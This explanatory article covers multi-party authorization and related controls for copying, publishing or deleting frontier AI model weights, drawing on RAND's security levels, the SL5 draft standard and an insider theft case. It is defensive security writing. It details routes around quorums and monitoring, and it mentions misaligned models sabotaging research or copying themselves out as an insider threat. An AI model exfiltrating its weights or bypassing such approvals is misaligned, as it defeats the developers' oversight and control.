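# Multi-party authorization for exporting, moving or deleting frontier model weights

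## What model weights are and why one person should not control them

Multi-party authorization is a control that allows an operation to run only after two or more authorized people have agreed to it. Banks use it for vaults, and armed forces use it for nuclear weapons. AI developers have proposed it for copying, moving, deleting or publishing the weights of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day. These are ordinary file operations that one engineer with the right permissions can carry out in an afternoon, and some of them cannot be undone.

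A language model turns the user's text into lists of numbers, multiplies them by large tables of other numbers, layer after layer, and converts the last result into probabilities for the next piece of text. The numbers in the tables are the weights. To train the model, the developer starts with random weights, runs enormous amounts of text through the model, and adjusts each weight slightly in whatever direction improves the predictions. RAND's *Policy Currents* (2024), a newsletter of the American research institute, described weights as numeric variables "representing everything a model has learned". The weights are what the developer paid for. The program that does the multiplying is short by comparison, and much of it is standard public code.

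Even a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up only two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive small enough to carry in a pocket.

### What a copy is good for

Anyone who has the files and can rent a few servers with suitable chips can run the model, possibly without the developer ever knowing. Most safeguards operate outside the model and are not copied with the files. These include filters on the developer's servers that screen requests and answers, limits on accounts, and staff who ban abusers. The developer also trains the model itself to refuse certain requests. But that training leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place, and whoever holds the weights can train the model a little further, on examples of compliance, until the refusals fade. This takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used in the original training.

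A thief might not even have to remove a model's guardrails. The news site Transformer, in *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, pointed out that researchers who evaluate models often work with "helpful-only" variants, which lack the guardrails of the public versions. The weights of those variants are stored on the same company's disks.

Every developer has multiple copies of a model's weights to guard. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, and chips fail, so the training software periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a complete set of the current weights, usually with some extra numbers needed to resume the run. A checkpoint from the last days of training may be nearly as good as the finished model. Once the model is in service, each group of chips that answers users (an inference server) has to load the full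 set of weights, and a popular model needs many such groups, often in several buildings. Developers also keep backups and compressed versions, which store each weight in fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run. At four bits per weight, a trillion-weight model shrinks to half a terabyte, which also makes it easier to steal.

Partners hold copies too. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quoted OpenAI's October 2023 statement that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models "outside of OpenAI and our technology partner Microsoft". Even this restrictive policy left two companies with systems, administrators and backups to secure. A rule that covers only the "master" file in the main storage system therefore gives little protection.

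### What has no undo

A developer can replace a leaked password or cryptographic key, but it cannot revoke leaked weights, because the file itself is valuable and works on anyone's hardware. The developer cannot patch or switch off a copy on someone else's machine. Even if it recovers a stolen drive, no test can show that the holder made no other copy. A developer that publishes weights has the same problem with everyone who downloads them, and each of them can pass the file on.

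Deleting a copy of a model's weights does no harm if other copies exist, but deleting the last one destroys the model. The person who types the command may not know whether any other copies remain. The developer could train again at full price but would get a different model, because the weights are affected by the random starting values, the order of the training text and small timing differences between thousands of chips. The training text itself may also have changed. Nobody could later test the lost model, for example to find out why it had behaved badly.

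By comparison, asking a second person adds little delay, perhaps minutes or a day. That delay is nearly always worth it before exporting or publishing weights or deleting the last copy, though it may not be for routine work that anyone can reverse.

A lone controller can also do damage by withholding access. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a literature review for Sandia National Laboratories, describes how Terry Childs, San Francisco's only critical network administrator, shut the city out of its own computer networks for weeks in 2008, including payroll information and police records. Nobody else had the keys, and he initially refused to surrender them even from jail. He eventually gave them directly to the mayor.

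### The vocabulary

Suppose an engineer, the requester, wants to copy a model's weights to a second data center. Under multi-party authorization, the system holds her command until a quorum of approvers has agreed to it. Engineers write the quorum as k-of-n, meaning k approvals from a group of n approvers. With a 2-of-5 quorum, any two of the five can approve the command, so work can continue while the other three are unavailable. Raising k makes collusion harder. Raising n makes it easier to find an available approver, but it also gives a thief more people to target. A 2-of-5 quorum requires two people in total if the requester may count as one of the k, and three if she may not.

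Two-person control is multi-party authorization with two people. Military and cryptographic texts also call it two-person integrity, the two-person rule or the two-person concept. Usually the second person approves what the first proposes. Pedersen describes a stricter, experimental system by Potter, Bellovin and Nieh, in which a change took effect only after two administrators had made it independently, each on a clone of the same machine. The researchers asked users to plant back doors (hidden ways into the system) of their choice. No two users built the same one, so the system caught them all. It would not have caught two administrators who agreed beforehand to plant the same back door.

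Split knowledge means dividing a key or code so that no one person knows all of it. The crude way is to give each of two people half the digits, but each then has only the other half to guess. Pedersen cites a better method, which Adi Shamir proposed in 1979. It divides a secret into n shares so that any k of them restore it and any k−1 reveal nothing about it. Unlike multi-party authorization, which protects an operation, split knowledge protects a secret. If two people combine their shares and one of them keeps the assembled key, that person can act alone from then on.

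Separation of duties gives different steps of a process to different people so that none of them can complete it alone. For example, one engineer prepares the export, another runs it, and a third checks what arrived. Pedersen notes that banks and computing departments often use "segregation" or "separation of duties" for what others call two-person control. The distinction is still worth keeping because people who each do one step may never look at the whole process, while an approver's job is to judge the whole request before it runs.

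Machines usually enforce authorization rules through cryptographic keys. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them only under set conditions, such as after a quorum has agreed. A key ceremony is the scripted, witnessed and recorded procedure by which people create, use or destroy an important key. An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected computing environment in a given time, which slows down a thief who avoids the approval process. Emergency access is a prepared way to bypass the normal approvals in urgent cases. The system logs each use, and someone reviews it afterwards.

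Multi-party authorization holds a command until a second person has had the chance to refuse it. A login check only confirms that the person at the keyboard owns the account, and a permission check only confirms that the account may run the command. A dishonest employee passes both. Two-factor login doesn't change that, because one person supplies both factors, such as a password and a code from a phone. Logs show investigators who copied a file, which may deter some people and will help convict others, but they don't stop the copy from getting out.

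Separation of duties also prevents misuse before it happens, if the system blocks each person from performing the others' steps. Split knowledge stops even an employee with a valid login from acting alone, because her share of the key cannot unlock anything by itself.

All of these controls deal with insiders, people with legitimate access who may be malicious, deceived or coerced. They deal with outsiders only when an outsider has to work through an insider's account. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security firm Irregular's summary of a RAND report that the firm's chief executive co-wrote, counts 38 distinct ways of attacking weights. The RAND report grades protection in five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A quorum of approvers helps somewhat against some of the 38 attacks.

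### Two keys at the bank

Pedersen found that two-person control was used to transport and store valuables well before the Cold War, although writers on security often trace it to that era's pairs of officers with launch keys. By 1855 an English railway was carrying gold in safes with two locks and keeping the keys at different ends of the line, so that nobody could open a safe on the train. Thieves managed to copy both keys with help from insiders.

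The oldest document he found that tries to stop custodians from misusing their own access is a report on the law of safe deposit companies, which rented out locked boxes in a guarded vault. A special committee of the American Bankers' Association presented it to a meeting at the Waldorf-Astoria in New York on 13 September 1904. The committee said a company should never keep a key to a box after renting it out. Two people should be present whenever the vault was opened or closed, an attendant should be there the whole time it was open, and the renter should watch his box being put back.

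The committee seems to have worried more about liability than theft. If a renter swore that his bonds had vanished and the clerks swore that only he had opened the box, a jury had to decide whom to believe. A company was in a far better position if its clerks could not open a box alone. A two-person rule protects an honest engineer in the same way when weights turn up somewhere they shouldn't be, which is a good argument to give staff who find the rule insulting.

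The committee also complained that attendants were often "handling both keys, the boxholder at times not even within sight". So some companies already had a second key, but they let one person use both, which gave no more protection than a single key. The same thing can easily happen in software when one engineer controls two accounts or an approver lends out a password.

According to Pedersen, the two-key box was standard practice by 1914. His evidence is an inheritance tax case that the National Safe Deposit Company lost, in which it argued that opening a box "required the joint act of the customer and the Company". Pedersen infers a general custom because the company did not present the arrangement as unusual. The inference is plausible, but it rests on one firm's brief. The arrangement is strong because the renter and the company wanted different things and had reason to watch each other,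 which is not always true of two engineers who share an office and a deadline.

### One engineer at Google

The best-documented recent case of an insider taking AI technology is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019 to work on the software of its supercomputing data centers. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged in *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* (2024) that Ding had legitimate access to confidential information about the hardware, the software platform and the AI models they supported, and that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023. To evade Google's data loss prevention system, which tries to detect and block confidential material leaving the company, he allegedly copied the contents of source files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes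 to PDFs and uploaded those. Later, while he was in China, a colleague allegedly scanned his badge at a Google entrance so that he would appear to be at work.

The count rose to more than 1,000 files in the second indictment, in 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and the trial evidence covered more than 2,000 pages. On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets, as the department announced in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but let the trade-secret convictions stand. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he did so because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended at the time of the uploads that he would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September the judge sentenced him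 to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too lenient. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

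The department's list of the trade secrets Ding took covers Google's custom chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into one machine, and a network card, but not model weights. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), design know-how is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's heads and, unlike weights, generally does not exist as a single digital artifact. A quorum for exporting weights would not have stopped Ding, and no company could require a second signature each time an engineer opens a design document.

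The case still bears on weights, because he seems to have got past every check that Google could apply to one person. He used his own account and had permission to read the material. The software that monitored outgoing data allegedly failed to recognise it, and the uploads went on for almost a year. Some of this would be harder with weights, because two terabytes do not fit into a notes application and a thief would need one of the company's routes for moving data in bulk. A company has far fewer of these routes than it has documents, and it can require a second person's approval to use each one.

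### Anthropic's proposal of 2023

The AI company Anthropic had recommended a similar control a little over seven months before Ding's arrest in March 2024. Its post *Frontier Model Security* (25 July 2023) called "two-party control" necessary for securing advanced AI systems and cited precedents including the vault that takes two people with two keys to open. The company wanted the pattern applied to all systems involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. Nobody would have persistent access to production-critical environments. An engineer who needed access would ask a coworker, give a business reason, and receive it for a limited time.

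Anthropic wrote that large technology companies already used two-party controls against insiders and the most advanced attackers, and that even young AI laboratories without a large enterprise's resources could do the same. It suggested that governments could soon require these controls of the AI companies and cloud providers they buy from. Anthropic wrote that it "is implementing" the controls itself, and that the design depends on a whole range of other security practices to work.

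The scheme's strength is that it covers far more than exports, since copies of the weights turn up in all of those systems. But the coworker approves only a period of access, not each action the engineer takes during it. Unless another control restricts the copy command itself, an hour of access may be long enough to copy the model.

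## Security levels, standards and company commitments

Whether one engineer can safely have access to the weights for an hour depends on who might exploit it. A hobbyist who scans the internet for badly protected servers will never get that access, but a foreign intelligence service might get its own candidate hired as the engineer. RAND (2024) therefore organizes its report on securing model weights by type of attacker. A developer using the report decides which attackers it has to stop, then looks up the security measures needed to stop them.

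The scheme sorts attacks into five "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5, by the skill and resources behind them, and matches a security level to each. The categories describe operations, so one organization's attacks can fall into several categories. For example, a half-hearted attempt by a skilled hacking group counts as OC2, though the group's best work may be OC3.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Independent layers of defense |
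|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: hobbyists, and experienced hackers attacking at random | none specified |
| SL2 | OC2: professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | none specified |
| SL3 | OC3: major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | OC4: the standard operations of leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 4 |
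| SL5 | OC5: the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | 8 |

A layer of defense counts as independent if it should hold even after an attacker has broken all the others. A quorum can be an independent layer, but it isn't always one. If the approval software trusts the same login system that guards the weights, an attacker who takes over that system can approve his own requests.

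To build the levels, RAND interviewed 32 experts, of whom 14 worked at frontier AI companies and only two specialized in insider threats. The experts judged how likely each category of attacker was to succeed with each of 38 methods against an average technology company with basic defenses. Their scale ran from 1 (a chance of up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent). RAND then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it counters. Bribing an employee scores 1 for OC2 and 4 for OC3, so it makes sense that approval by several people first appears at SL3.

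These numbers are rough because most of the experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and their views on bribery, extortion and planted employees varied widely. RAND's benchmarks are useful mainly for spotting a company whose protection consistently falls short of what experts would expect. RAND says they are not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

RAND's security levels address only the theft, copying and imitation of weights, not sabotage or loss, so they are a poor guide to who may delete a model. They also don't determine who may publish one, because guarding individual copies is pointless once everyone can download the weights. A level applies to every copy, so securing main storage at SL4 adds little protection if a research cluster holds a second copy at SL2.

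### Who may reach the weights at each level

At SL1, the developer restricts the weights to the groups of employees who need them and logs which account opened them and when. Employees may not share accounts, and anyone with sensitive access needs a second login factor. One person acting alone can still do whatever their account permits.

SL2 makes it harder to impersonate that person. The weights have to stay on servers and off laptops. Employees need a hardware key, a small physical device that proves who they are, for every "sensitive interaction". RAND's term covers direct access to the weights, code that can reach them, and code or settings that affect the system's security. Employees have to use the key each time, or again after a short gap such as 60 seconds, and the system records everything in a log that nobody can edit. But the whole relevant development team may have access, researchers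 may copy the weights to other servers that meet the same conditions, and no second person has to approve anything. SL2's threat model excludes insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

At SL3, the developer has to assume that the attacker may already be an employee or may have taken over an employee's computer. RAND first recommends cutting the number of people with access. Up to 100 people may run code they choose on the weights, through an interface that limits how much comes out. Up to 50 may work on the weights directly, on a network with no outside connections. Only 20 may be able to copy them. No one has permanent access, and no outside service has access at all.

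An employee who wants to make a full copy of the weights, for example to set up a new data center, needs approval from "multiple people" for that particular copy. One of them must be a key executive, such as the chief information security officer. The approval covers a fixed number of copies, all of which must stay inside the access control system. RAND does not give a number for "multiple", so a developer has to choose its own quorum.

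The minimum for each change to sensitive code is approval by two people. RAND considers it critical that nobody can bypass this rule, whether by using a "force submit" feature, opening the files directly instead of through the usual tools, or exploiting an existing flaw in the software.

Code changes need this much care because a short program can leak an entire model. RAND gives the example of code that reads out a single weight by its position in the file. It looks harmless, but anyone who runs it enough times can copy the whole model. An engineer who can choose the loss function, the measure of error that training minimizes, can also extract the weights. An approver who accepts an interface change without careful review may therefore be authorizing an export without knowing it.

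Other sensitive actions at SL3 need a security review before they run. The review in effect adds a second approver from the security staff, and RAND accepts that the delay may be significant. The benchmark's detailed text sets a two-person minimum for code, requires multiple approvals for full copies, and sends everything else to the security reviewers. Its summary table is easy to misread because it lists "multiparty authorization" as a protection for sensitive interactions in general.

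One of the experts' biggest disagreements was over how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to about the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND argues that narrower interfaces ease the conflict, since a researcher who can only send inputs and receive limited outputs is much less dangerous than one who can read the file. However, these interfaces would rule out many existing workflows that give the user full access to the weights, including popular software for debugging models and studying how they work inside.

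SL3 is also the first level with an insider program. The company runs background checks on all employees and extensively screens those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems every six months. It teaches staff to recognize and report suspicious behavior, and may have them sign a statement that it will prosecute anyone who tampers with sensitive files. To support the emphasis on reporting, RAND cites a U.S. Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 percent of the cases, people had noticed worrying behavior or changes in behavior before the arrest. In most cases, though, the study found no evidence that anyone had, which is a good reason not to rely on colleagues alone.

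At SL4, two people are no longer enough for physical access. RAND wants guards and electronic systems to ensure that no individual "or pair of individuals" can get to the machines without further approval or validation. It also wants at least 24 hours between the proposal and final approval of changes to the code that controls access to the weights. Without this delay, an attacker who controls two employees' computers could propose a malicious change and approve it a minute later. The delay gives other people time to notice the change and block it.

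The SL4 insider program has two tiers. Everyone with access to internal resources falls under a program like the one the U.S. government requires for classified data. For people with direct access to the weights, RAND models the program on the Personnel Reliability Program, under which the U.S. military vets and monitors people who work with nuclear weapons. The company should also test employees' integrity occasionally, although it is unclear how well such tests predict behavior. It should vet its investors, who could pressure it to relax security. Employees should know whom to tell about illegitimate access, including someone outside the company, such as the FBI, if a senior official is involved. Outside reporting matters for any quorum that includes executives, because subordinates may find it hard to refuse them.

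At SL5, nobody may interact with the system alone, however trusted they are. Several people must review and approve any information that leaves the isolated network. Executives and staff who handle sensitive material get bodyguards and other protection to make them harder to threaten.

SL5 also forbids spare keys. If the holder of a password or security key loses it, the data is permanently lost, and there is no procedure for appealing to someone higher up. For example, if a developer splits the key to its only copy of a model among five people, any three of whom can restore it, the model is lost once three of them lose their shares. To prevent such a loss, the developer would need either several copies under separate keys or some form of emergency access, but SL5 forbids emergency access.

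For models in service, RAND would rather not let people decide whether to export the weights. It proposes a version of the hardware security module that holds the weights, runs the model, and has no function for releasing the file, so even a corrupt quorum could not export them. In 2024 RAND knew of no such device, and it listed several open problems, including how a company would copy weights to new devices when demand grew.

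The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, disagreed about details of SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, and others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### What can start now and what takes years

According to RAND's newsletter, the report includes actions that AI organizations can take right away. Most of the SL3 approval rules seem to be among them. A company can shorten the list of people with access, require a second approval for code and start screening staff with the tools and managers it already has, so the main requirement is a willingness to accept slower work.

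Confidential computing takes longer. With this technique, the chip decrypts and processes data inside a sealed area that the computer's own administrator cannot read. For weights, it would deny access to many of the people a quorum has to guard against. The experts agreed overwhelmingly that it is important, and in mid-2024 RAND called it feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production.

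SL4 may require companies to change how they set up their data centers, because at that level the most critical points must be protected by hardware rather than software. RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. It generally advises companies to get one level working properly before paying for the next, since costs rise steeply. A company that needs several levels within a few years should start early on any work that takes a long time.

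Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national program to do this early work on hardware, software, personnel and facilities, so that the United States could protect its AI systems at SL5 if that became strategically important. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort, has a similar aim. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force's participants include decision-makers from AI laboratories, data center operators, chip providers and national security leaders. It wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

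### Dual authorization in NIST's catalogue and the SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), written for the task force, begins to set out requirements for the highest level, SL5. The preliminary draft, version 0.1, came out in March 2026. It is an overlay on SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls maintained by the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An overlay keeps the wording of the original controls, fills in the blanks that NIST leaves for each organization, and adds guidance. The draft is deliberately partial, covering what companies have to plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips, so SL5 may still require controls that the draft omits.

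The catalogue covers multi-party authorization in control AC-3(2), Dual Authorization, which is NIST's name for two-person control. Thiergart and colleagues reproduce the control in full. It requires an organization to "enforce dual authorization for" a list of privileged commands or other actions, and the organization writes the list. A company could therefore comply with the control as written even if its list omits model weights, so anyone assessing a claim of compliance needs to see the list.

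NIST advises organizations to consider rotating the duty of approving requests to reduce the risk of collusion. If the same two people always approve each other's requests, a dishonest engineer knows whom to win over and has months to do it. With rotation, she has to recruit several colleagues or wait for the right one to come on duty. But rotation needs a larger pool of approvers, while at SL3 and above fewer people should have access to the weights. A developer can reduce this conflict by letting people approve exports without giving them the ability to copy the weights themselves.

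NIST also tells organizations to consider the risk of dual authorization where public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. For weights, this is a reason not to apply the same rule to protective actions as to exports. Staff should be able to cut the network connection through which a model is leaking without waiting for a second approval.

For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues still let the company decide which operations need two people, but they want it to emphasize those involving covered models (the models it has designated as needing SL5 protection) or the cryptographic keys that protect them. They require at least one of the two people in any operation on weights to be a custodian, someone cleared to the highest of five personnel levels. They also expect technology to enforce the rule, through an approval workflow or split knowledge of a cryptographic key, so a written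 policy alone would not be enough.

The draft still calls for authorization by only two people, although it compares the attacker to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. An operation of that size could plausibly recruit or threaten two employees. Thiergart and colleagues say only that dual authorization reduces the risk from a single compromised person. As a backstop, they rely on a physical limit on the data that can leave the protected area, which should hold even when people fail.

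They consider the two-person rule particularly important because private companies cannot vet people as thoroughly as governments can. The five personnel levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, are their best private substitute for security clearances. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modeled on the one that U.S. government applicants use, and at the top two levels the company also interviews the candidates and their references. Obligations grow with each level:

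- from SenL-3, employees report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs;
- from SenL-4, they acknowledge the dual authorization rules and give notice of travel;
- at SenL-5, they follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after they leave the company.

The company rescreens SenL-5 custodians every 13 months, whereas RAND suggested every six months for people with access at SL3, two levels lower. Between screenings, Thiergart and colleagues rely on intensive monitoring and on suspending access when warning signs appear. They leave open whether this monitoring could conflict with privacy law in states such as California and Illinois, and they ask whether private vetting can ever be good enough for SL5 without government involvement.

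Two-person rules also apply to the rooms. All hardware on the SL5 network must be kept in "Red Zones", areas built to the standards that U.S. intelligence agencies use for their most secret material. Two authorized people must be present at all times, and only custodians may enter unescorted. A custodian must accompany a chip supplier's technician throughout a visit, and someone must log what the technician does. The rule appears to require a second authorized person in addition to the custodian, because the technician is not authorized.

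Inside the network, the systems that hold covered models run in "Weight Enclaves", which run only software that the company has tested, put on a list of permitted programs and cryptographically signed. Engineers cannot type code into a live session, as researchers commonly do elsewhere. The AI chips themselves check the signatures, even those on the small programs that carry out individual mathematical operations. Thiergart and colleagues also want protection against combinations of harmless-looking operations, since an attacker could chain approved programs together to leak data that none of them would leak alone. An approver who checks each program separately could miss this.

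The draft has no explicit rule that two people must approve each change to this software. It requires testing and implies human review, but a signature only shows that someone with the signing key accepted the code. If one engineer controls that key, she can change the systems that hold the weights without anyone else's agreement. RAND requires two approvals for sensitive code at SL3, and its SL5 includes all the lower levels, so applying RAND's requirements would close the gap. A company that works from the SL5 draft alone should add use of the signing key to its own list of actions that need dual authorization.

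Thiergart and colleagues also include AI systems in the draft's threat model, treating a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company as a distinct form of insider threat. They argue that many of the defenses against states would also work against such a model, but version 0.1 contains no measures designed specifically for misaligned models. This leaves open whether, under dual authorization, an AI agent working with an employee's permissions can make a request, or even give an approval, in her name.

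### What companies have promised

Several AI companies have published frameworks that base a model's required protection on its capabilities, often by naming the kinds of attackers to keep out. In 2024 RAND observed that these frameworks had not yet defined concrete plans for security measures. A reader could learn that a company meant to resist criminals without learning whether one employee could copy a model.

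Anthropic gave more detail in May 2025, in its report on the protections for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a level in its own framework. The report listed two-party authorization among more than 100 security controls and put sophisticated insiders out of scope.

ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 have similar names but different requirements, so a company could fully meet its ASL-3 commitment and still fall short of SL3. Insiders are among the main reasons for the SL3 measures, and these include sophisticated insiders, whom ASL-3 exempts.

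Under Anthropic's narrower commitment, two-party authorization is still useful against stolen logins and employees who act on impulse. But Anthropic does not claim that its controls would stop an employee who prepares carefully and deceives or recruits an approver. Its 2023 post on two-party control did not exclude this case.

The SL5 draft does not commit any company either. Thiergart and colleagues thank many contributors, including OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head of information security, but note that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of the draft.

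A company's list of controls does not show that the controls work. From SL2 upward, RAND recommends that an accredited outside firm review the system and try to break in before the system is considered secure. From SL3, the outside team should be elite and well funded, with access to the design, the code and an employee's login. The login is the most useful part of the test for a quorum, because the company can see whether a team with one genuine account can get a copy of the weights out before a second person approves.

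Under the SL5 draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the Red Zones. This is weaker than the requirement for government facilities for secret material, which need government accreditation. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

In the United States, an executive order and the National Insider Threat Policy require organizations that handle classified information to run insider threat programs, according to NIST's catalogue. The requirement depends on whether the information is classified, so a model worth billions of dollars to a thief can fall outside it. NIST suggests that the same standards can also improve the protection of unclassified information, though companies can choose whether to use them that way.

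Public estimates of the security level that laboratories have reached are vague. In its 2026 report on algorithmic insights, RAND wrote that most frontier AI developers "might already be implementing" the measures required at lower security levels, because these are close to good industry practice. This estimate describes the industry as a whole and doesn't certify any one company. If "lower" means SL1 and SL2, the estimate also doesn't indicate whether developers use multi-party authorization, since a company can meet both levels while letting one person copy the weights alone.

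## Choosing the operations to protect and the number of approvers

NIST's dual authorization control leaves the list of protected operations for the developer to fill in. The developer has to find every operation that could give one person a usable copy of the weights or destroy the last copy, then decide how many people must approve each one. In a submission to NIST on software security, Google recommended multi-party controls so that a single person cannot destroy or leak data. It also asked for particular attention to highly privileged operations, including both accidents and attacks involving them.

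### Operations that release or destroy weights

The list is longer than "copy" and "delete":

- Reading or copying the files. A program that can read a file can write the contents somewhere else, so read access amounts to permission to copy.
- Decrypting the files. Someone who already has the encrypted weights needs only the key, or a key service that will decrypt on request.
- Replicating or snapshotting storage. A snapshot is a frozen image of a whole disk, which the storage system makes without opening any file on it. An engineer who may not open the weights could snapshot the disk, attach the image to a machine she controls and read it there. Restoring a backup to a new place has the same effect.
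- Changing the access policy. An engineer who can do this alone can give herself any permission she lacks.
- Changing the approver list, the size of the quorum or the approval software.
- Deleting the weights. This includes overwriting the files, destroying the only decryption key, and setting a clean-up rule that removes old files a month later.
- Publishing the weights, which may take no more than switching a storage folder from private to public.

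Moving weights is a copy followed by a deletion, so it needs approval for both.

The protection is only as strong as the easiest way to get the weights. If copying the files requires three approvers but creating a snapshot requires none, a thief will use a snapshot. An administrator who can edit the approver list alone can also replace every approver with accounts she controls and approve any request. Any change to the rule therefore needs at least as many approvers as the strictest operation it protects.

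A developer can't require approval for operations on a copy it doesn't know about. At SL2, RAND tolerates untracked copies inside the company's network if the company either prevents copies that break the storage rules or regularly searches for them. At SL3, the weights may exist only in a small number of centrally managed places. A developer needs something close to the SL3 arrangement before a quorum gives much protection.

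People with approved access could steal the weights gradually. RAND suggests that approved researchers could run any code on the weights if each may take out no more than a gigabyte a month, with a hard limit of, say, 50 such accounts. If all 50 used their full quota to steal the four-bit version of a trillion-weight model, they would have it in ten months. RAND also suggests capping total output at less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year, which would prevent this. Raising either cap and adding accounts should both be protected operations.

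Closing all these paths is expensive. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 experts for *Expert Survey*. Access control and key management for weights were among eight research areas that the experts rated highly important but thought $10 million over two years was unlikely to advance much. The sample was small and each expert rated only a few areas, so the ranking is a rough guide at best.

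### What machines may do without a vote

Inference servers have to load the model's weights every time they start, which may happen hundreds of times a day and at any hour. A training run saves checkpoints throughout. If each of these events needed human approval, the service would stop whenever the approvers were asleep, and approvers who see hundreds of identical requests soon stop reading them.

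The usual solution is a standing machine permission. People vote once to let a particular program, on particular machines, read the weights for a particular purpose. The program can then do so without further approval, and people vote again only if someone wants to change the program, the machines or the purpose. Google has been moving its operations in this direction under the name "Zero Touch". Engineers lose direct access to production systems and work through automated tools that make predictable, controlled changes. Google says this requires extensive automation and resilient multi-party approval.

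The permission is safe only if the program cannot output the weights. For a public chatbot, RAND proposes an interface that accepts text and returns only the model's output. For fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), it proposes two functions. One runs an input through the model and returns the result from the last layer. The other passes the error signal for that layer back through the model to the inputs. Trusted researchers can do a good deal of training with these two functions without being able to open the weight file. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues achieves a similar effect by restricting training and inference to tested, signed code inside the Weight Enclaves.

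People who guard cryptocurrency make a similar exception. They often keep funds in a "multisig", a wallet that pays out only when several people have signed. Security Alliance's *General Rules*, guidance from a cryptocurrency security group, allow a departure from the normal threshold for operations that are frequent but tightly constrained by software, such as adjusting a rate within narrow bounds. The narrow bounds justify the exception. A program that loads model weights onto servers meets this condition if it is restricted to a fixed list of servers, but not if its operator can name any server, because the operator could then use it to export the weights.

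Automatic deletion needs limits too. A training job can safely delete its own old checkpoints once a newer one has passed a test, but it should not have permission to delete the finished model or any checkpoints that someone has marked to keep.

### A sample table of quorums

Security Alliance's *SFC*, a checklist for organizations that run multisigs, checks whether they classify their multisigs by risk and apply controls in proportion. Operations on weights can be classified mainly by whether they can be undone and how often they happen. An operation that nobody can undo should have more approvers, but one that happens every day can't have many. These requirements seldom conflict, because irreversible operations are mostly rare.

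The quorums below are illustrative. No standard prescribes them, and a developer with a staff of thirty would need smaller groups.

| Operation | Can the developer undo it? | How often | Sample quorum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading weights for approved training or inference | Yes | Many times a day | None; standing machine permission |
| Changing code that can read the weights | Only before it runs | Daily | 2-of-5, plus an egress limit |
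| Giving a researcher temporary access inside the protected environment | Mostly | Weekly | 1-of-5, plus an egress limit |
| Deleting one of several verified copies | Yes, by copying another | Weekly | 1-of-5 |
| Copying or snapshotting to an approved site | Mostly | Monthly | 2-of-5, including an executive |
| Copying or decrypting anywhere else | No | A few times a year | 3-of-7, including an executive |
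| Publishing | No | A few times a year | 3-of-7, including an executive, plus a week's notice |
| Deleting the last copy or its only key | No | Almost never | 3-of-7, plus a 30-day delay |
| Changing access policy, machine permissions, egress limits or the approver list | Yes, but not what happened in the meantime | Monthly | 3-of-7, plus a 24-hour delay |
| Cutting off access or stopping a transfer | Yes | In emergencies | None; any one person on duty |

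In this table, the requester never counts toward the quorum, so even 1-of-5 requires two people. If she is one of the approvers, she is excluded from the group for her own request.

Requiring more approvers to publish weights than to export them would not stop three people who can get a copy out of the building, because they could upload it themselves. A larger quorum could still lead to a better decision about publishing, but that depends more on who the approvers are than on how many there are.

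The row for code is a compromise. By the easiest-path argument, changes to code that can read the weights should need the same quorum as an export, but no company could assemble three senior people for every daily change. The egress limit therefore has to ensure that a malicious change that two reviewers miss still can't send out a whole model quickly.

One-approver deletion could also let a saboteur delete five copies one at a time, each time pointing out truthfully that others remain. The system therefore has to count the surviving copies itself, taking pending deletion requests into account, and require the larger quorum to delete the last one.

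### The arithmetic

A quorum can fail in two ways. An attacker may control enough approvers to push a request through, or an honest requester may be unable to reach enough of them. Suppose each of $n$ approvers has the same chance $p$ of being compromised (bribed, threatened, or working with a hacked account) and that these events are independent of each other. The chance that at least $k$ of them are compromised is

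$$P_{\text{compromised}} = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, p^{i} (1-p)^{n-i}$$

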